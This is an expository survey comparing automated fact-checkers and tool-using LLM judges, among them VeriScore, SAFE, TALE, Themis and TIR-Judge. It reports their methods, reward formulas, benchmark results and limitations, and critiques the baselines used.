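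Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts. The annotators preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of the 360 comparisons. The test left out SAFE's relevance check. That check might have removed some of the unverifiable claims, but the results above suggest it would have removed good ones too.

Even a checkable claim may have no useful evidence online, or none in the short previews a search engine shows. Annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with the search results and found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and left 42.2% undecided. VeriScore labels both of the last two groups "unsupported", so most of the claims it counts against a model lack evidence and have not been shown to be false. FEVER has a separate label for each group.

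More searching often does not help. Song and colleagues took 15 undecided claims and looked further, including on the full web pages. Two were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed group of archaeologists finding Roman weapons on a summer afternoon. A full page confirmed one claim. Of the other 12, they found weak evidence against one and nothing for or against the other 11. A model that reports obscure but true details can therefore score worse than one that repeats well-known facts.

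### When every claim is true and the answer is still bad

Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England, which says that she was queen, that her father annulled his marriage to her mother, that she lost her place in the line of succession, and that her half-brother became king. Each statement is well supported, but the biography never explains how she regained her place and became queen, which is arguably the most important part.

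F1@K would not reliably catch this omission. Its recall only counts supported claims up to K, so 20 supported claims about Mary's childhood would earn full recall. Detecting the omission would require an explicit list of what a good answer must contain, which neither FActScore nor SAFE has.

An answer can also mislead by putting true facts side by side. For example, a biography might say that a hospital investigated a surgeon after three patients died, and that she left the hospital the following month. Both claims may be true, but if the investigation cleared her and she left for a better job, the reader gets the wrong impression. Checking the claims one at a time cannot detect this, because neither claim states the false suggestion. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may be unsuitable for text with intentional or implicit deception. AVeriTeC's annotators had a label for such cases,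 but they read each claim as a whole.

### Faster checkers and checkers that split less

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the time and computation needed to check every claim separately. For an average answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 calls to a model that extracts claims, 23 Google searches, and 23 calls to a model that checks the evidence, according to Rajendhran and colleagues. This takes about 100 seconds, which is too slow for the score to serve as a reward during training.

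VeriFastScore, an alternative to VeriScore, searches for each sentence instead of each claim, combines the results, and has a small model trained on VeriScore's outputs do the splitting and checking in one pass. It is 6.6 times faster. Its results closely matched VeriScore's in a ranking of a dozen language models by average score (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect), but less closely for individual answers (0.80). It gave the same label as VeriScore to 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different label to 17.6%, and missed another 15%.

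These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, not with human judgment, so VeriFastScore could agree perfectly and still repeat all of VeriScore's mistakes. The paper's recall formula also differs from VeriScore's because it counts unsupported claims toward K. With K at 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.4, and adding 15 unsupported claims doesn't change the score. Under VeriScore's formula, the same addition would lower it to 0.25.

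Zhao and colleagues reduced the cost in another way with BAFE, a two-level checker. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim and runs a single Google search. BAFE agreed with the human majority on 89.31% of the 786 claims, almost 5 percentage points more than SAFE. It cost $0.067 and took about 7 minutes per answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia pages give more context than search previews, and that SAFE's five searches often returned duplicates or distracting material. They tested agreement only on biographies, for which Wikipedia is an unusually good source.

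*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that splits sentences only when they are complicated. The system first maps the people, things and places in a sentence as a network of connections. If the network is small and in one piece, the system checks the whole sentence. If the network is spread out or in separate parts, the system checks the connections individually. When some remain undecided, it writes a more specific claim about them and searches again.

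Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with the older methods on answers to general and scientific questions. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported sentences that a checker passes and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects, so a checker that passed everything would score 50%. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE scored 53.5%, VeriScore 64.5% and ElementCheck 64.8%. SAFE had reached 84.48% agreement in Zhao and colleagues' test, but that test used different texts and scoring, and ordinary agreement can be high if most claims are true and the checker rarely rejects anything.

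ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore is less clear than its advantage over SAFE. On 2,468 sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore had checked, ElementCheck scored 73.8% at separating supported sentences from the rest, against 74.4% for VeriScore, a difference that could be chance. When they also had to separate contradicted sentences from undecided ones, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%. ElementCheck made about 26 model calls per answer, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE.

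The second search made the largest difference in how many errors ElementCheck caught. When the system could run a second search for any sentence, overall accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 81.7%, but the share of unsupported sentences it caught rose from 16.1% to 52.0%. Giving the checker 20 search results instead of 10, without a second search, lowered that share to 10.9%. When the closer checks were limited to complicated sentences, the share was 56.1%, and the proportion of sentences that needed a second search fell from 58.6% to 21.4%.

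## Adding search and code tools to an existing judge

SAFE scores one answer at a time and checks only its facts. Developers often need a judge to choose between two answers, which may contain programs or calculations. Findeis and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and Apple built the Evaluation Agent for this purpose. It adds a fact-checking tool and two code tools to an existing judge. This is prompted tool use, in which a model such as GPT-4o follows written instructions to call the tools and use their results, without extra training.

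### How the Evaluation Agent reaches a verdict

One test question asks what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. In one answer the tower has nine storeys, and in the other it has eight. A judge without tools has to recall the right number or choose on other grounds.

The Evaluation Agent first has the model fill in a form about each answer. The model records whether the text contains facts that a web search could check, whether it could come from a wiki page, and whether it solves a maths problem or merely reports a word count. The model also scores how likely a search is to help, from 0 to 5, and answers one question about code and another about arithmetic. These replies determine which tools run. If they trigger tools for only one of the two answers, the system chooses at random between using the tools and using the ordinary judge.

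The fact-checking tool, which would run on the Pisa answers, follows SAFE but leaves out the relevance check so that the judge can weigh which facts matter when it makes its final decision. The tool makes up to three searches per claim and returns a list of claims, each marked with a green tick or a red cross. The judge receives these marks but not the search results, so it cannot distinguish a claim that a source contradicted from one that no source mentioned.

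The code tool sends the question and the program to OpenAI's code interpreter, with instructions to treat the program as a student's work, think of tests and run them. The maths tool uses the same interpreter but prompts it to act as a maths tutor, because the code tool had worked poorly on mathematics in early trials. Finally, the model receives the question, both answers and the tools' results, then picks the better answer and gives a short reason.

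### The same tools beside a weak judge and a strong one

Findeis and colleagues compared the system with four ordinary judges. Two simple judges, running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, had little more than an instruction to select the better text. The third came from AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used benchmark. The fourth, ArenaHard, runs on GPT-4o with a long prompt instructing it to write its own answer before comparing the two texts. The table shows how often the simple judges and ArenaHard chose the right answer on three of the tests.

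| Test | Pairs | Simple judge | Simple judge with tools | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 100 | 63% | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| Hard code | 310 | 31% | 71% | 38% | 72% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 483 | 75% | 93% | 88% | 93% |

The simple judge in the code row runs on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and in the other rows on GPT-4o.

The scores with tools hardly differ within a row, largely because Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool runs for different judges and changed only the fallback. The system needed the fallback for 2.2% of the long factual pairs and 0.2% of the hard coding pairs, so ArenaHard's long prompt had almost no effect on the results with tools. On factual answers, nearly the same tool-using system gained 18 points over a weak baseline and 2 points over a strong one.

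Changing the prompt alone raised GPT-4o's score from 63% to 78%. Adding the tools raised it another 2 points, or two pairs out of 100, which is less than the sampling error of about 4 points on a score of 80%. Findeis and colleagues averaged over five runs, which evens out the judge's randomness but doesn't make up for the small sample.

They also gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter directly, with either the ArenaHard prompt or the simple one, but without the form and the separate steps. This did not notably improve results on any of four datasets. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o also often ignored the required format, so the program could not read its verdict. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models with more training in tool use may need less guidance.

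Other work suggests changing the prompt before adding tools. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) compares four additions to a judge, none of them a tool, on a benchmark where the judge must pick the best of four answers. Nearly all the available gain came from combining several verdicts and from adding one sentence about what matters in that type of task. But the prompt doesn't always make much difference. In one test from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), three prompts with different amounts of detail gave accuracies between 96.0% and 96.8%. The spread was wider on cases labeled ambiguous, from 61.8% to 66.3%.

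### Factual errors inserted by hand

To make the long factual pairs, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 100 questions twice. They then introduced one to three errors, such as a wrong number, name or date, into one answer of each pair and corrected any obvious mistakes they noticed in the other.

This design favours the fact-checking tool, because each inserted error is a single wrong detail that a search for one claim can catch. The test includes no answers that are worse because they leave out something important or arrange true facts misleadingly. Checking claims one by one misses those faults, so the result may not carry over to answers that have them.

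The design could also understate the gain. The answers that are supposed to be better probably still contain some of GPT-4o-mini's own mistakes. If a search finds one and the judge chooses the other answer, the test counts that as an error. Three non-expert human annotators agreed with the intended label 76.83% of the time when they chose an answer, and they declared a tie in 18% of cases. Leaving out the ties probably raises the humans' score relative to the judges', since people tend to declare ties on the hardest pairs and the judges had to choose every time.

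### Human programs against GPT-4's failures

The hard coding pairs use competition problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. One problem asks for the smallest number that is at least as large as a given number and whose digits repeat every *k* places. For 1234 and *k* = 2, the answer is 1313. Running a program on inputs like this can expose errors that are hard to see by reading the code.

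Each pair contains a correct program that came with the dataset and a failing program by GPT-4. The unaided judges chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that language models may prefer text that resembles their own.

Without tools, the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge scored 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it is picking up some real difference between the two groups of programs. Reversing every verdict would have given a score of about 69%, almost as good as the 71% it reached with tools, without running any code. Much of the 40-point rise therefore comes from cancelling a bias that the dataset brings out, and 19 of those points only bring the judge up to the level of guessing. If both programs in a pair came from the same model, an unaided judge would probably start closer to 50%, and the gain would look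 smaller.

Even so, 72% is well above chance, and it may understate what the tests found. The model that makes the final decision also reads both programs, so the preference for GPT-4's style can still lead it to choose the wrong one. The interpreter also has to generate most of its tests, and weak tests can miss the error.

### Maths problems that GPT-4o had already failed

For one maths test, Findeis and colleagues took 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and paired each wrong answer with the official one. The judges with tools chose correctly about 56% of the time, close to guessing. The ArenaHard judge, which had no tools, did better than all of them.

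One problem asks how many years it will take before a lemon tree starts earning its owner money. The tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to look after, and it grows seven lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The yearly profit is $7.50, so the tree pays for itself after 12 years, and GPT-4o answered 12. The official answer is 13, because the owner only starts to make money in the thirteenth year. Both answers use the same arithmetic, and a program that divides 90 by 7.5 would wrongly confirm 12.

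The selection puts the tools at a disadvantage because the judge also runs on GPT-4o. A model that misread a problem when solving it is likely to misread it again when writing a program to check the solution. Two of the official answers were also wrong. On these, the judges with tools consistently preferred the correct answer and were marked wrong, but this changes the scores by less than 2 points.

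RewardMATH, the maths test in the table, pairs a correct solution with a randomly chosen wrong one, and is not limited to problems that GPT-4o failed. On this test, the tools reduced ArenaHard's error rate from 12.1% to 7.5%, although the 7.5% figure comes from a single run. Together, the two results suggest that running code helps a judge catch mistakes in working but does little when the model has misunderstood the question.

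### When the tools cost accuracy

On easy coding problems, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The simple GPT-4o judge was already right on more than 97% of these pairs, so the tools could correct at most five in each set of 164. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code tool added noise. Their form includes a question about whether running code might help to assess an answer, but none about whether the judge is likely to be right without it. The tool therefore also runs on problems where it makes more errors than the judge does alone.

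The system was tested on questions outside the tools' purpose using 1,554 answer pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. These were mostly ordinary chat, and 740 concerned safety, where the better answer is often a refusal. The system used no tools on 73.9% of the pairs. Any drop in accuracy was under 2 points, and accuracy rose slightly with the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge.

They then examined 30 of these pairs on which the system had used a tool and chosen wrongly. In 9 cases it had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked the answers to a dangerous request and preferred the more accurate answer to the refusal. In 18 cases the judge was also wrong without tools, so the tool had not caused the mistake. Six of those 18 also involved an unsuitable tool on a safety question. The review covered only general questions, so it does not explain why the system still failed on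 more than a quarter of the hard coding pairs.

### Themis, a judge trained to use tools

Two years earlier, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, had trained a judge to use tools. Their judge, Themis, is a reward model, which gives each answer a number that can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers by minimising

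L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where r(x, y_w) is the score of the better answer to question x, r(x, y_l) is the score of the worse one, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss becomes small when the better answer scores much higher. Themis's training adds a penalty for failing to predict the text of the tool calls, the tools' results and the reasoning that follows them. The model thus learns to write a call, read the result, explain it and then give a score.

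Li and colleagues trained Themis on 13,604 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote the tool calls, the reasoning and many of the wrong answers, while people ran the tools. On 1,469 test questions of the same kinds, Themis gave the right answer the higher score 93.3% of the time. A model of the same size trained without tools did so 75.6% of the time.

The change in accuracy varied greatly by tool. Accuracy reached 100% on questions about the weather and the calendar, where a single look-up gives the answer. On translation it rose from 33.7% to 90.9%. As with the hard coding pairs, the largest gain came where the judge without tools did worse than guessing. On questions that needed a Google search, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 64.9%. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each tool, search raised accuracy from 65.1% to 76.1%. They attribute the fall on search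 questions to overlapping and messy data, much of it from Reddit.

Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis's scores depended on the tools' results. They took questions that Themis had judged correctly and altered those results so that the right answer became wrong, for example by changing New York's weather from sunny to raining. Accuracy dropped only slightly, so the scores followed the tool. A faulty weather service could therefore have led Themis to reward a wrong answer.

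Themis did not generalize well to other material. On 150 pairs of ordinary conversations, it scored 55.0%. When Findeis and colleagues ran it on their own datasets, it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than guessing. They caution that their setup may have caused the low scores, and that Themis's code tool expects ready-made tests, which most collections of paired answers lack. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later approach that trains a judge to write and run Python.

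### TALE, a judge that searches more than once

*TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) returned to prompted tool use but let the judge plan each search based on the results of the previous one. It decides whether a short answer is true or false. TALE writes its first query from the question alone, so that the answer can't influence that search, and reads the top three results. A model summarises them, compares the summary with the answer, notes what is missing and writes a more specific query. After three rounds, it gives a verdict based on all the summaries and notes. For example, TALE rejected an answer that said Félix Hernández threw baseball's most recent perfect game in 2012, because its search found that Domingo Germán had thrown one in 2023.

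Badshah and colleagues measured agreement with the majority vote of three human raters using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the humans agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. A judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, even if it agrees with the humans on most verdicts.

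The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini judging its own answers to 300 questions from each of two datasets. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several sources.

| Judge | AmbigQA (κ) | HotpotQA (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.381 | 0.375 |
| Majority of ten verdicts, no search | 0.515 | 0.493 |
| Majority of three different models, no search | 0.609 | 0.527 |
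| One search | 0.658 | 0.583 |
| TALE, three rounds | 0.914 | 0.701 |

A single search provided more than half of the total gain on both datasets. Without search, the judge passed 79% of its own AmbigQA answers and 77% of its own HotpotQA answers, compared with 59% and 48% with TALE. The searches thus mainly removed false passes. Agreement fell when Badshah and colleagues added a fourth round, a drop they attribute to redundant and irrelevant material.

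The figure of 0.914 is the best case. When the same judge assessed answers from GPT-3.5, kappa was 0.796 on AmbigQA and 0.557 on HotpotQA. For Gemini's answers, it was 0.746 and 0.693. These scores are still far above the judge's scores without search, which never exceeded 0.394. The human raters saw the datasets' reference answers and treated them as the main standard, so the scores measure how well TALE recovers those answers. If a reference answer is out of date and TALE finds the newer fact, TALE's score falls.

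A pass from TALE doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the answer, because its instructions allow the model to rely on its own knowledge if the searches are inconclusive. TALE also judges only the final answer. One response was correct that the tennis player Sherwood Stewart was born before Javier Frana, but gave Stewart's birth year as 1957 instead of 1946. TALE found the mistake and still passed the response.

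Better evidence also didn't help when TALE misread the question. A model was asked when the new Royal Liverpool Hospital opened "before redevelopment" and answered 2022. TALE found that the hospital first opened in 1978 and reopened in 2022, but accepted the answer because it took the question to be about the reopening.

Badshah and colleagues estimate that the process costs about $0.002 and takes 27 seconds per answer, compared with $0.75 and three minutes for human rating. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) describe the same search loop under a new name and report that judges without outside evidence accept too many wrong answers and invent reasons for accepting them.

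## TIR-Judge, a small judge trained to run code

TIR-Judge learned to use its tools mainly by trial and error, whereas the Evaluation Agent used its tools without any training and Themis learned by copying transcripts. Ran Xu and colleagues at Emory University and Google describe TIR-Judge in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. They gave small open models a Python interpreter and rewarded them for reaching the right verdict with code that ran. TIR stands for tool-integrated reasoning. The larger of the two sizes starts from Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

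### A letter with forty O's

One test question asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away, written in English and all in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. Answer A is in capitals throughout. Answer B has some lowercase letters and garbled phrases such as "PLEASE SEND Oast THOUGHTS".

TIR-Judge writes a short program that counts the O's in each answer and checks whether the answer is all in capitals. The program finds 58 O's in answer A and 60 in answer B, and only A is all in capitals. The judge chooses A.

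Without the interpreter, the original Qwen3-8B counted line by line. It found an O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none. It gave answer A a total of 23, although its own line counts add up to 26, and answer B a total of 20. It concluded that both answers failed, then chose B for having more O's.

Both letters pass the letter count, so the verdict depends on the judge also testing the capitals. The program did not test whether the texts were in English or made sense as letters. The question suits code unusually well because one line of Python can check each of the two deciding requirements.

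TIR-Judge follows the loop that You and colleagues describe, using a growing transcript as its notes. Each round adds reasoning, a program and the program's output to the transcript, until the judge writes its verdict. If a program crashes, the interpreter returns only the last line of the error message, which keeps the transcript short.

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had earlier shown, in *T1*, why small models need this help. They asked a model with 1 billion parameters to check sums of three to ten three-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell as the sums got longer, and letting it run code removed most of the fall. They also offer a proof that, without a tool, a near-perfect checker of equations a + b = c, with a and b below M, must store an amount of information that grows with M³. The proof treats every sum as a separate fact to memorise, but a model that had learned to carry digits would need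 to store far less, so the experiment is better evidence.

Kang and colleagues used the tool as a filter. Their system multiplies a solution's ordinary score by 1 if the solution passes the tool's check and by 0 if it fails, so it rejects a correct solution that wrongly fails the check, however high its ordinary score. TIR-Judge can instead weigh the program's output against everything else it has read.

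### What the reward pays for

Xu and colleagues trained the judge on 26,361 examples. About 8,000 cover mathematics, 6,500 code, 3,600 other reasoning, 3,300 following instructions, 4,000 general helpfulness and 1,000 safety. Some examples come with human preferences. For others, the researchers sampled answers from open models and graded them with a program or a known solution. They removed training questions whose wording overlapped with the tests.

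The reward for one attempt at a judgment is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 · 1[R_t = 1 and R_f = 1])

- R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the ground truth and 0 otherwise. In pointwise judging, the better answer must get the higher score.
- R_t is 1 if every program runs without error and the judge calls the interpreter at most three times.
- R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format. On safety and general helpfulness questions, the judge must also have used no tool.

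The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong verdict therefore earns 0, a correct one that breaks a rule earns 0.1, and a correct one that breaks none earns 1.

The small reward of 0.1 can still act as a punishment, because training compares each attempt with others at the same question. It makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose three of eight attempts earn 1, one earns 0.1 for a right verdict with a crashed program, and four earn 0 for wrong verdicts. The average is about 0.39, so training discourages the 0.1 attempt along with the wrong ones.

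The rule for chat and safety questions should prevent the Evaluation Agent's mistake of fact-checking answers to dangerous requests. But it applies to every question in those categories, even when a check would help. If a helpfulness question includes a calculation, the judge loses nine tenths of its reward if it runs the calculation.

The reward also does not depend on whether the program tested anything relevant. A judge could count the commas in two answers, guess, and still get the full reward half the time. Useful checks increase the expected reward only by making the right verdict more likely.

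TIR-Judge's training does not update the model on the interpreter's output, to keep the model from memorising results. Li and colleagues had done the opposite with Themis, penalising it for failing to predict what its tools returned.

### Two ways to start the training

A model that writes poor code earns few rewards to learn from, so Xu and colleagues tried two ways to prepare the small model for reinforcement learning. For TIR-Judge-Distill, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, write about 10,000 example judgments with code. The small model learned to reproduce the ones with correct verdicts before it began reinforcement learning.

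TIR-Judge-Zero is trained without a teacher, starting with reinforcement learning. The improved model then makes four attempts at each training question. Xu and colleagues keep only attempts with a right verdict, the required format and no code errors, then choose one per question, preferring short transcripts or those with few tool calls. They train a fresh copy of the original model to reproduce the chosen transcripts and run reinforcement learning on it again. They ran this cycle twice. Training on the chosen transcripts without reinforcement learning gave only modest gains.

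The 8B version of Zero took 29 hours on eight graphics processors and cost about $690, compared with 11 hours and $340 for Distill. In pairwise judging, Zero and Distill each won three of six tests. The small model could therefore learn without imitating a stronger one, though it still needed the 26,361 labels, because every reward depends on knowing which answer is better.

### Results on six tests

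The table gives pairwise accuracy, in per cent. PPE Correctness combines five sets of questions, each pairing a right answer with a wrong one.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with Python | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
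| CodeJudgeBench (programs) | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 87.0 | 86.2 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 90.1 |
| RM-Bench (chat, maths, code, safety) | 77.9 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| JudgeBench (maths, code, knowledge, reasoning) | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.0 | 75.4 | 74.6 |

Giving the untrained Qwen3-8B an interpreter hardly changed its score on PPE and lowered it on the other five tests. The drop was largest in pointwise judging, where its score on IFBench fell from 55.9 to 27.1. Ties get half credit in that scoring, so a judge that gave every answer the same mark would have scored 50. After training, the 8B judge scored 66.8.

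Syntax errors in the code fell from 4.95% to 1.20%, but that drop probably explains little of the ten-point gain on PPE. Xu and colleagues credit better reasoning and better code. However, they also ran the Qwen models with the longer reasoning mode switched off, which probably left more room for training to help.

Most of the gain on PPE came from questions that a program can check. Accuracy rose by 22.4 points on IFEval, whose instructions resemble the one about the letter O, by 13.8 on mathematics and by 11.0 on short Python programs. It rose less on MMLU-Pro (2.8) and GPQA (1.2), which depend more on knowledge. The tool could explain this pattern, but so could practice on similar questions, because the training data consisted largely of mathematics, code and checkable instructions.

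Python raised Gemini's pairwise accuracy by 3.2 points on PPE but lowered it by 3.3 points on RewardBench. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to their cap on tool calls. Gemini sometimes kept calling the interpreter until it hit the cap and never finished its verdict, so part of the loss comes from how they ran the test. In pointwise judging, Gemini's RewardBench score rose from 80.7 to 81.3.

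A larger judge that reasons only in text can still do better. RRM-32B, which has four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge and was trained on 420,000 examples, scored 75.3 on PPE, about the same as TIR-Judge. It scored 76.3 on CodeJudgeBench, seven points more than TIR-Judge, although an interpreter ought to help most in judging programs. TIR-Judge led on IFBench, 68.9 to 60.8.

Xu and colleagues also had TIR-Judge choose among several attempts by another model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 3 with a single attempt. With 16 attempts, it solved 13 when TIR-Judge 8B chose by pairwise comparison and 4 when the most common answer was used. A stronger model, Qwen-3-32B with its reasoning mode on, solved 24 with one attempt, 25 with TIR-Judge and 26 with the most common answer. TIR-Judge helped most where right answers were rare among the attempts, since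 taking the most common answer misses one that only one or two attempts reached.

### Facts that Python cannot look up

On RewardBench 2, which asks the judge to pick the best of several answers, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 73.4 overall, against 76.5 for Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4. It did better than Opus 4 on mathematics (84.1 to 74.9) but worse on factual questions (64.8 to 82.7).

Running code does not close that gap. An interpreter without web access can work out a sum or count letters, but it can only check a name or date against what the model puts in the code. If the model has a date wrong and writes a program that compares the answer with that date, the program will run without errors and confirm the mistake. Other small judges share this weakness. TIR-Judge-Zero 4B scored 59.3 on the same questions, although it beat the 8B version on mathematics.

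Search would be the obvious remedy, and Kang and colleagues gave their small models a retrieval tool for knowledge questions. But training a judge to search may be harder than training it to calculate, since Themis lost accuracy on search questions when it learned several tools at once.

### Separating the tool from the training

TIR-Judge has a code interpreter and extra training that the original Qwen3-8B lacks. To separate the effects of the two, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with code did consistently better on reasoning and instruction-following tests, so the interpreter helped on those tasks beyond what training alone provided. The text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety.

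Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, built a verifier for mathematics from Qwen3-4B. Another model writes up to 128 solutions to a problem, the verifier scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. The score is the probability the verifier assigns to the word "True" after examining the solution.

The verifier examines each solution twice. The forward pass starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. The backward pass starts from the final answer and checks whether it meets every condition in the problem. This should catch mistakes like the one in the lemon tree problem, where the arithmetic was right. In both passes the verifier first lists the checks it will make, then carries them out, running up to three Python programs, and then gives a verdict.

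Zhang and colleagues compared three versions on MATH500 and on questions from China's university entrance examination. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the verifier chose from 128 solutions.

| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| Two-pass verifier without Python | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| Two-pass verifier with Python | 79.0 | 57.4 |

Python accounts for 1.6 points (eight problems) of the 6.6-point gain on MATH500 and 2.3 points of the 5.5-point gain on the entrance examination. Its share of the gain varies with the number of solutions per problem. With 64 solutions, Python added only one problem on MATH500. With 32 solutions, the two-pass method without Python gained nothing on the entrance examination, and Python added 2.6 points.

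Structure does not fully explain the gain without Python either. The full system was fine-tuned on about 15,000 examples and trained with reinforcement learning on 50,000 more, while an untrained two-pass verifier beat Qwen3-4B by at most 2.6 points on the entrance examination. The two-pass verifier also writes about 8,300 tokens (word fragments) per solution, against 2,600 for Qwen3-4B, and takes nearly three times as long. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rises when the verifier examines a solution several times and averages the scores, so some of the advantage may come from doing more work. Running Qwen3-4B three times on each solution would be a fairer comparison.

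The choice of baseline matters even more for the paper's headline result, a 25.2-point lead on MATH500. That is the finished system's lead over a reward model that scored 53.8, far below the 72.4 that Qwen3-4B scored before any changes.

The records of tool use are consistent with Python playing a modest role. The verifier ran an average of 1.60 programs when its verdict was right and 1.34 when it was wrong. It ran no program for at least half of its wrong verdicts. Running one might have prevented some of these errors, but reasoning mistakes may also be more common in problems that need little calculation.

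### Better scores from the same evidence

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* improves a judge without training it or giving it tools. An ordinary judge gives a score from 1 to 5 and discards its uncertainty. Suppose it is 60% inclined to give one answer a 5 and 40% inclined to give it a 4, and for another answer the split is 90% and 10%. It gives both a 5. The new method uses the averages, 4.6 and 4.9, which put the second answer ahead. The full formula also averages over several readings and several criteria:

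R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g)

Here x is the task, τ the record of an attempt at it, C the number of criteria, K the number of readings and G the number of possible scores. The term p(v_g | x, c, τ) is the probability of score v_g under criterion c, and φ turns that score into a number.

The main test uses Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents complete by typing commands into a computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Raising the number of possible scores from 1 to 20 raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Replacing one broad question with three narrower ones (whether the attempt met the requirements, whether the output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors) gave an accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of the three alone. Using sixteen readings instead of one raised accuracy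 by about three percentage points. These gains are similar in size to those from giving the mathematics verifier Python.

One example shows where the gain comes from. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs line by line. The other never checked its query against the real database. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary judge preferred the careful attempt 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. With averaged scores on the same five-point scale, the careful attempt won 69 times and lost 31. With 20 possible scores, it won 77 times and lost 23. The ordinary judge never chose the wrong attempt, so a user who could leave ties undecided might prefer it.

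The judge ran no commands here, but the records it read included the results of commands the agents had run. Its best evidence was one agent's comparison of the two outputs. Finer scoring thus made better use of outside information already in the text. It could not have shown whether an agent had misreported its results, or whether two queries that nobody had compared gave the same answer.

Using the method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%, so the method captured a little over a third of the possible gain.

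### Writing the check in advance

TIR-Judge writes new code for every judgment. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5 builds a library of reusable checks during training. For each question, the agent picks a suitable check from the library or adds one. To add one, it can write a program, such as one that extracts the final answer or runs test cases, or download a published specialised reward model. Unlike TIR-Judge, the agent has a reference answer that its programs can check answers against.

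Feng and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, code, translation and conversation. Its average score across the tests rose from 29.1 to 47.2, compared with 45.9 when GPT-5 graded each answer directly and 44.4 with hand-written rules. RLAR also used about a fifth as many GPT-5 tokens as direct grading.

More than a third of the rise came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the score went from 32.0 to 93.7. Part of that gain probably came from answer format. Qwen3-8B scored 0 on the same problems under three ready-made reward models because it learned to write its answers in the format that a different dataset requires.

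When Feng and colleagues removed the agent's ability to write programs, its mathematics and coding scores fell. Removing the downloaded reward models lowered its chat and translation scores, and choosing checks at random lowered almost every score. In a separate test on 400 questions from RewardBench 2, the agent only had to choose which of 50 existing reward models should judge each question. Accuracy was 90.4% when GPT-5.1 chose, 87.2% with the best single model, and 78.4% with a random choice. The agent added no new checks, so the gain came entirely from matching the judge to the question.

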